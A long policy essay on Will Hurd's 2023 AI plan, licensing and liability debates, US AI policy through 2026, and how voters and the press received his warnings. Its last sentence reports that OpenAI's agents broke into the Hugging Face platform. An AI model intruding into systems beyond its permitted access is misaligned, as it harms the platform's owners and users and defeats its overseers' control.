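That is a fair description of the order's main rule for developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. They did not need anyone's approval. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

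C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore cross Biden's line after about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, only a fifth of the threshold. The order would not have required a report on the model that had frightened Hurd, which is a better argument against it than the one he made.

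The threshold had an advantage over Hurd's definition because developers can calculate C before training, but may not know how autonomous or how easy to misuse a model is until they have built it. The Defense Production Act let Biden collect information from companies, but the general power to block releases that Hurd wanted would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

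### Who would gain from a license

Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in May 2023, while Hurd was still on OpenAI's board. The Washington Examiner's *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for 'harnessing' AI* noted the similarity when Hurd's plan came out. Critics saw OpenAI's support for licensing as a reason to oppose it. In the week of Altman's testimony, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that OpenAI could easily afford compliance costs, while a promising start-up might stay small to avoid them. The law professor Daniel Lyons made a similar argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). He did not doubt that Altman was sincere about the risks, but warned that licensing would reduce both the number of competitors and the ways in which they compete.

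The usual reply is that a license can be limited to the most powerful models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and a company that can afford to train such a model can afford to test it. This is a good answer for a narrow license but a weaker one for Hurd's, because his definition could cover small companies whose software makes decisions about loans or medical care. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

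Americans for Prosperity also warned that licensing would help China catch up. Hurd wanted to beat China, so he had reason to take this objection seriously, and his answer was to make the process quick. A 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead if David Sacks was right to put it at three to six months. But during the review the developer could keep using the model internally and training the next one, so a permit required only at release would do little to slow the United States in a race for capability. Because it would apply only at release, the permit would also miss dangerous internal use, and extending it to cover that use would strengthen the China objection.

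### Certifying what nobody can measure

Hurd wrote that permits would hold AI to "safe, reliable and agreed upon standards", but no agreed standards existed for the most serious risks. Lyons argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model can behave in unexpected ways across an almost unlimited range of uses. He asks how a government could certify models as safe if their own developers cannot eliminate the models' false statements. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said in the article Encode reposted that approval would create "a false sense of security". Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom, who supports regulation, also said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is difficult to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants independent verifiers who are accountable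 for real-world results.

This is the strongest objection to Hurd's claim that a permit would ensure safety, but it is a weaker objection to testing. If testers find that a model can give a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon, they have good reason to stop its release, even if they could not prove a different model safe. A company deciding for itself whether to release a model faces the same measurement problems and also has a product to sell. An accurate permit would list the tests a model had passed. The government would also keep watching for problems after release, as Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, recommended.

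Licensing could also give officials power over speech. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", rules that require people to get the government's permission before publishing. Americans for Prosperity asked whether GIPPR, a conservative chatbot, would have received a license. Hurd did not address this. A permit based on tests for hacking or weapons would be easier to defend than one based on his broader criteria, because officials would have less reason to judge a model's opinions.

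### Liability

Hurd argued for liability by pointing to two earlier technologies that he thought had escaped ordinary rules. In the essay, he wrote that Americans would lose $10.5 trillion to cybercrime in 2025, partly because courts and lawmakers do not treat software as a product subject to strict liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness as in an ordinary negligence case.

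The $10.5 trillion is a forecast for the whole world, not just for Americans. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures started with an estimate of $6 trillion for 2021 and added 15% a year. The total equals about a third of what the US economy produces annually. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. Many victims never report a crime, but actual losses would have to be more than 600 times that to reach Hurd's number. Over half of the reported losses came from investment fraud and business email scams. These work mainly by deceiving people, so stricter liability for software makers would have done little to prevent them.

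Hurd's point about software liability is better. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and software companies use license terms to limit their liability. But he made a gradual legal development sound like a single decision when he told the Harvard Political Review that "we carved software out of product liability laws" in the 1970s. Courts are also starting to change course. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.

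His other example was social media. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, while a newspaper can be sued for libel over a reader's letter. Hurd had this backward in the Harvard interview when he said that "we carved it out of" the act, which contains the protection. He also wrote that social media was causing more self-harm among teenage girls, which researchers dispute. A National Academies review in December 2023 did not find that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

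Section 230 probably protects AI developers much less, because it covers content from other people and a chatbot produces its own answers. Refusing AI any "special exemptions" would therefore mostly preserve existing law. Americans for Prosperity also wanted to keep existing law, and argued against creating licenses on the grounds that four federal agencies had promised to enforce current laws against AI companies. Hurd went further in his example of a bank, in which he wanted both the bank and the people who built its AI to answer for violations of banking law. Many of those laws apply mainly to lenders, so extending them to developers would be a real change. He never explicitly asked for strict liability for AI, although his complaint about software suggests he leaned toward it.

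Lyons would rely on lawsuits and companies' reputations instead of permits. He cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to the public. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defenses. Anthropic acted responsibly without a government order, but the next developer might not. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against very large disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. If AGI could do harm on the scale Hurd described, he was therefore right to want permits as well as liability.

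### Pay for creators

Hurd wanted the same royalty rule to apply to AI and books. He gave the example of an author who profits from a book that uses more of Hurd's blog than copyright law's fair use rule allows, and who would owe Hurd royalties. He thought applying this rule to AI would give people a reason to keep producing the writing and images that developers need for training.

The difficult question is whether training on someone's work is fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Hurd also wanted creators to be paid when AI-generated content uses their work, but developers usually cannot trace an answer to particular works among the millions in the training data. Adobe, which he cited as a model, pays contributors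 to its stock-image library for material it uses in training, and that use is much easier to track.

### US policy in December 2026

American policy has moved toward Hurd's proposal, especially since Mythos. In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order to require government testing and approval before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said in remarks reposted by Encode that developers would release models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order that followed was much weaker. In it, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials got no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier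 Models* (2026).

The White House finished a testing framework in August but did not publish it. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without seeing the rules, companies can hardly prepare for a permit, and voters cannot judge whether it works.

Congress has three main proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them, and the table shows them alongside Hurd's proposals.

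| Proposal | Who tests the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hurd's permit | Not specified; the developer applies to NIST | No permit, no public release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

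Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to Hurd's proposed permit. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Altman and others had called for licensing before Hurd did, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the bill.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, addresses problems that Hurd's plan leaves open. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and again before release, so the developer in the earlier example would face a check in January. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, which is much more specific than Hurd's demand that AI follow existing law. All three bills would let states keep stronger rules of their own. Hurd complained about a "patchwork"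 of state and city rules but did not say whether a federal permit should replace them.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

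## How voters, the press and AI safety advocates responded

Hurd tried out his ideas about AI on New Hampshire voters two months before he published his plan. On 20 July 2023 he spoke and took questions for an hour at Dartmouth College, and Valley News quoted four people's reactions. Jim Rubens, a former state senator who chaired the local Republicans, was "not certain" that AI would resonate with voters in the area, though he saw merit in a candidate who understood technology. Patty Anderson, a labor economist at Dartmouth, found Hurd "sensible and non-crazy" but more focused on technology than she had expected. She said she was not worried about jobs because buggy-whip makers had found new work when cars arrived.

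Mac Hadden, a student, asked about education and felt that Hurd mostly offered AI as a solution for schools. He would also have liked to hear about taxes. Another student, Josh Paul, liked that Hurd had experience and had not supported Donald Trump from the start.

Most of these doubts were about whether AI mattered enough to voters. Nobody quoted in the article disputed that AI could be dangerous, but nobody expressed fear of it either. Anderson came closest to disagreeing with Hurd, but only about jobs, and she endorsed his description of AI as a tool. A listener who thought of AI as something like the internet had little reason to rank it above taxes. Four people, three of them from a university campus, aren't a representative sample of New Hampshire's Republican voters. When a reporter asked Hurd whether voters shared his concern, he did not claim that they did, but said his job was to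 talk about "the things that are actually important".

### Polls, debates and the end of the campaign

In the week of the Dartmouth talk, a University of New Hampshire poll had Hurd at 1% among the state's primary voters, level with Mike Pence and far behind Trump at 37%. A national Morning Consult poll from 14 to 16 July had him at 0%. The Texas Tribune's *Will Hurd drops out of 2024 presidential race* (2023) reported that he had rarely polled above 1%.

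Polls are poor instruments for measuring a message's effect on a candidate this small. The standard error of a poll result is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the candidate's share and n is the number of people in the sample. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Comparing two such polls adds the errors of both, so a change of about 1.1 points could easily be chance. A speech on AI that doubled Hurd's support from 1% to 2% might therefore have gone unnoticed.

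Hurd's own figures were more encouraging. On 27 September, only a week after publishing his AI plan, he reported more than 50,000 donors and 3% in New Hampshire polling in *Statement by Will Hurd on the Campaign's Next Steps* (2023). That could mean his support had tripled in a state where he campaigned often, but he did not say which poll he meant, and results can vary between pollsters.

Hurd never took part in a debate. To qualify for the first, on 23 August, a candidate needed at least 1% in several polls and 40,000 donors. Ballotpedia's *Will Hurd presidential campaign, 2024* records that Hurd announced on 17 August that he had enough donors, and that the Republican National Committee ruled five days later that he had not met its criteria. But Weissert (2023), in the Associated Press article *Former Texas congressman Will Hurd suspends long-shot 2024 presidential bid*, wrote that Hurd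 fell short on donors as well as polls. Hurd called the polling standards "arbitrary". He had also refused to sign the party's pledge to support the eventual nominee, because he would not back Trump, so meeting the polling and donor thresholds would not have been enough to qualify.

Hurd withdrew on 9 October 2023, 19 days after publishing the plan, and endorsed Nikki Haley. He said he was withdrawing because Republicans needed to unite behind one person who could defeat both Trump and President Biden. WFTV, a Florida television station, quoted part of his statement, in which he said his team had accomplished as much in 14 weeks as many rivals with "significantly higher name ID and cash advantage".

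Hurd's opposition to Trump explains the result at least as well as his warnings about AI do. Weissert described the campaign as one "built on criticizing Donald Trump" and did not mention AI. An audience of Iowa Republicans booed Hurd in July for saying that Trump was running to stay out of prison. Asa Hutchinson, who also criticized Trump but did not make AI his signature issue, was at 0% in the same New Hampshire poll. The pollsters cited above asked only whom people would vote for. To isolate the effect of the AI message, they would have had to describe Hurd to some voters with the message and to others without it, or at least ask his supporters and opponents for their reasons.

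Many voters may not have known that AI was Hurd's subject. When he entered the race, he named inflation, immigration, crime and homelessness as the country's biggest problems, and presented AI as a way to create jobs. On 6 September, the technology section of his website, as Ballotpedia copied it, dealt with cyber defense and did not mention AI. Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission at a televised New Hampshire town hall in July. But he published his warning about harm on the scale of nuclear war almost four months after he left the race, so voters never had a chance to accept or reject it at the polls.

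### The press

Reporters were more interested in the plan than voters were, mainly because of who wrote it. Axios marked its story as an exclusive, called the plan the first on AI from a Republican candidate and said that Hurd's position was notable "given his deep AI credentials". Nextgov and the Washington Examiner also reported that he was the first, and both described his record in technology policy.

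Axios noted that Vivek Ramaswamy and Doug Burgum, rivals with backgrounds in the technology industry, had avoided specifics on AI. It also described Hurd's "National Strategy for AI" as a congressional resolution he claimed credit for, a more careful description than his own. The Examiner noted that Sam Altman wanted licensing too. Both outlets reported that Hurd had failed to qualify for the debates.

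But none of the stories quoted anyone with an opinion of the plan. Nor did they report whether NIST or any other agency could run a permit system, or how anyone would decide which models needed a permit. Axios repeated Hurd's figure of 85 million threatened jobs without mentioning the new jobs predicted in the same forecast. The Examiner repeated Hurd's claim to have held the first hearing on AI, a claim Axios corrected in its own story. That claim, about his biography, was the only one of Hurd's that any of the three visibly checked.

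His essay of January 2024 received similar treatment. The Hill's headline featured the GPT-4 briefing that had frightened Hurd, and the article quoted him at length, including his comparison with nuclear war. It did not quote OpenAI, another director or an AI researcher. It also left out his claim that engineers had shown the board future advances with "mathematical certainty", which an outside expert could have assessed more easily than his fear. Politico interviewed him on its technology podcast the same day, but its magazine had published the essay, so the interview is weak evidence that the essay attracted attention elsewhere. The episode notes emphasize his two years on the board and his view that AI is too powerful to leave to a few people in Silicon Valley, but do not mention the briefing.

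A light search found no published rebuttal of the plan or the essay, though one may exist. This doesn't imply agreement, because opponents of licensing had already argued against it in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for it, and they had little reason to do so again in response to a candidate with 1% of the vote. None of the stories about the plan or the essay quoted an official who supported Hurd's proposals.

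### AI safety advocates

The most enthusiastic response came from dyusha, a director of the Vermont research group Cavendish Labs. While driving through New Hampshire in the summer of 2023, dyusha looked up nearby campaign events and found that one with Hurd was about to start at Saint Anselm College. It was probably the town hall that Ballotpedia lists for 21 July, the day after Hurd's Dartmouth talk. dyusha went expecting to be bored, and described the event on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom consider AI one of the greatest dangers.

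About 15 people attended, including Hurd's staff and a camerawoman from NBC. After some stories about the CIA, Hurd brought up alignment, using that word. dyusha paraphrased him as saying that as AI systems get larger, people understand them less well and find it harder to make them do what people want. Hurd and dyusha then talked for about ten minutes. dyusha, who had found Hurd's website generic, came away "pretty thoroughly impressed" by his knowledge and his ability to find good advisers on AI policy.

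The post is better evidence of what Hurd said than of his support among AI safety advocates. If the date is right, he spoke about AI in New Hampshire on consecutive days. The people quoted at Dartmouth talked about jobs, schools and taxes, while dyusha noticed his mention of alignment. Hurd may have given different speeches. It is also likely that someone already worried about alignment was listening for it, whereas a voter hearing the word for the first time might not have remembered it.

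dyusha gave Hurd no chance of winning, but wondered whether advocates should help him reach the debate stage, where he could explain alignment to a national audience. A commenter thought the idea good but the first debate very unlikely, and suggested that Hurd would need a big boost, such as an endorsement from Elon Musk. Donations from the forum's readers might have helped Hurd reach the donor threshold, but they could not have raised his standing in the polls by themselves, and he would still have had to sign the pledge.

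This was one person's impression, which dyusha said took about five minutes to write, and one sympathetic reply. It shows that Hurd could discuss alignment well enough to impress someone who knew the subject, but it is no evidence that AI safety organizations supported him.

### Hurd's public profile after the essay

Others still mentioned Hurd's time at OpenAI when introducing him, even as he talked more about other subjects. Personal AI (2024) announced in July 2024 that he had joined its board and praised him as an advocate of responsible AI development. In August 2025, Newcomer's *Will Hurd on Silicon Valley's Defense-Tech Gold Rush* (2025) covered the counter-drone systems made by CHAOS Industries, Hurd's employer at the time, and how start-ups sell to the Pentagon.

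That September, four months after his panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, Hurd discussed AI in daily life, warfare and schools at a chamber of commerce lunch in Georgetown, Texas. The Williamson County Sun's *How AI can affect warfare, education* called him an "AI expert" and said he had served on an advisory board for OpenAI. He had actually been one of the directors who governed the company, a much stronger credential for his warnings.

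By April 2026 Hurd had joined Icon, an Austin company that builds with 3D printers. He discussed demand for military housing in Axios' *Austin 3D firm Icon hires Will Hurd* (2026). The podcast Austin Next still introduced him that year as an OpenAI board member, in an episode mainly about construction. AGI does not appear to have been the main subject of either appearance.

### Comparison with Helen Toner

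Helen Toner drew a much stronger reaction than Hurd when she criticized OpenAI in May 2024, four months after his essay. Fortune (2024) covered her podcast interview about Altman's firing. So did *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) in Channel Futures, a trade publication for technology resellers, who would not normally follow a boardroom dispute. Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published a reply to her and Tasha McCauley's article in The Economist, citing a law firm's review that had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

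Two years later, Toner's criticism became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors watched her video testimony, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility when they questioned him.

The difference most likely arose because Toner accused a famous person of lying. She said, for example, that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. Altman's defenders had to respond to that. Toner had also voted to fire him, so she could explain a decision that had puzzled reporters for six months.

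Hurd accused nobody, so OpenAI had little to deny and reporters had no conflict to cover. Bloomberg Law had linked his departure from the board to his presidential run, and he remained on friendly terms with Altman. His story about GPT-4 reflected well on OpenAI because it implied that the company had built something extraordinary, and his main proposal resembled one that Altman had made to the Senate eight months earlier.

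Toner drew more attention than Hurd, but it was not necessarily attention to the dangers of AI. At an Axios event in 2024, she said that people who hear "existential risk" think of killer robots and overlook many other ways AI could go badly. *Former OpenAI Director Warns There Are Bad Things AI Can Do Besides Kill You*, Al-Sibai's article on these remarks, opened with her part in removing Altman. In court, the lawyers used her to argue about Altman's honesty. The Hill's story on Hurd was less prominent than the coverage of Toner, but more of it concerned what AGI might do.

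Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, got attention for a warning in September 2026 without falling out with the company, as he was joining its nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said he was not joining to endorse or criticize OpenAI's safety practices in particular, but he did not think the company or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

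The warning made headlines in China the next day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) reported that humans were already losing control of AI systems, though the warning had described this as a risk. According to the article, Christiano also headed the government's center for testing AI models, which is part of NIST, the agency that Hurd had wanted to issue permits.

Christiano differed from Hurd in several ways that could explain the coverage. He was joining the board, whereas Hurd had already left it. He had also helped develop the methods used to align language models, and he expected the danger soon. His warning came less than two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, when readers could imagine loss of control much more easily than in January 2024.
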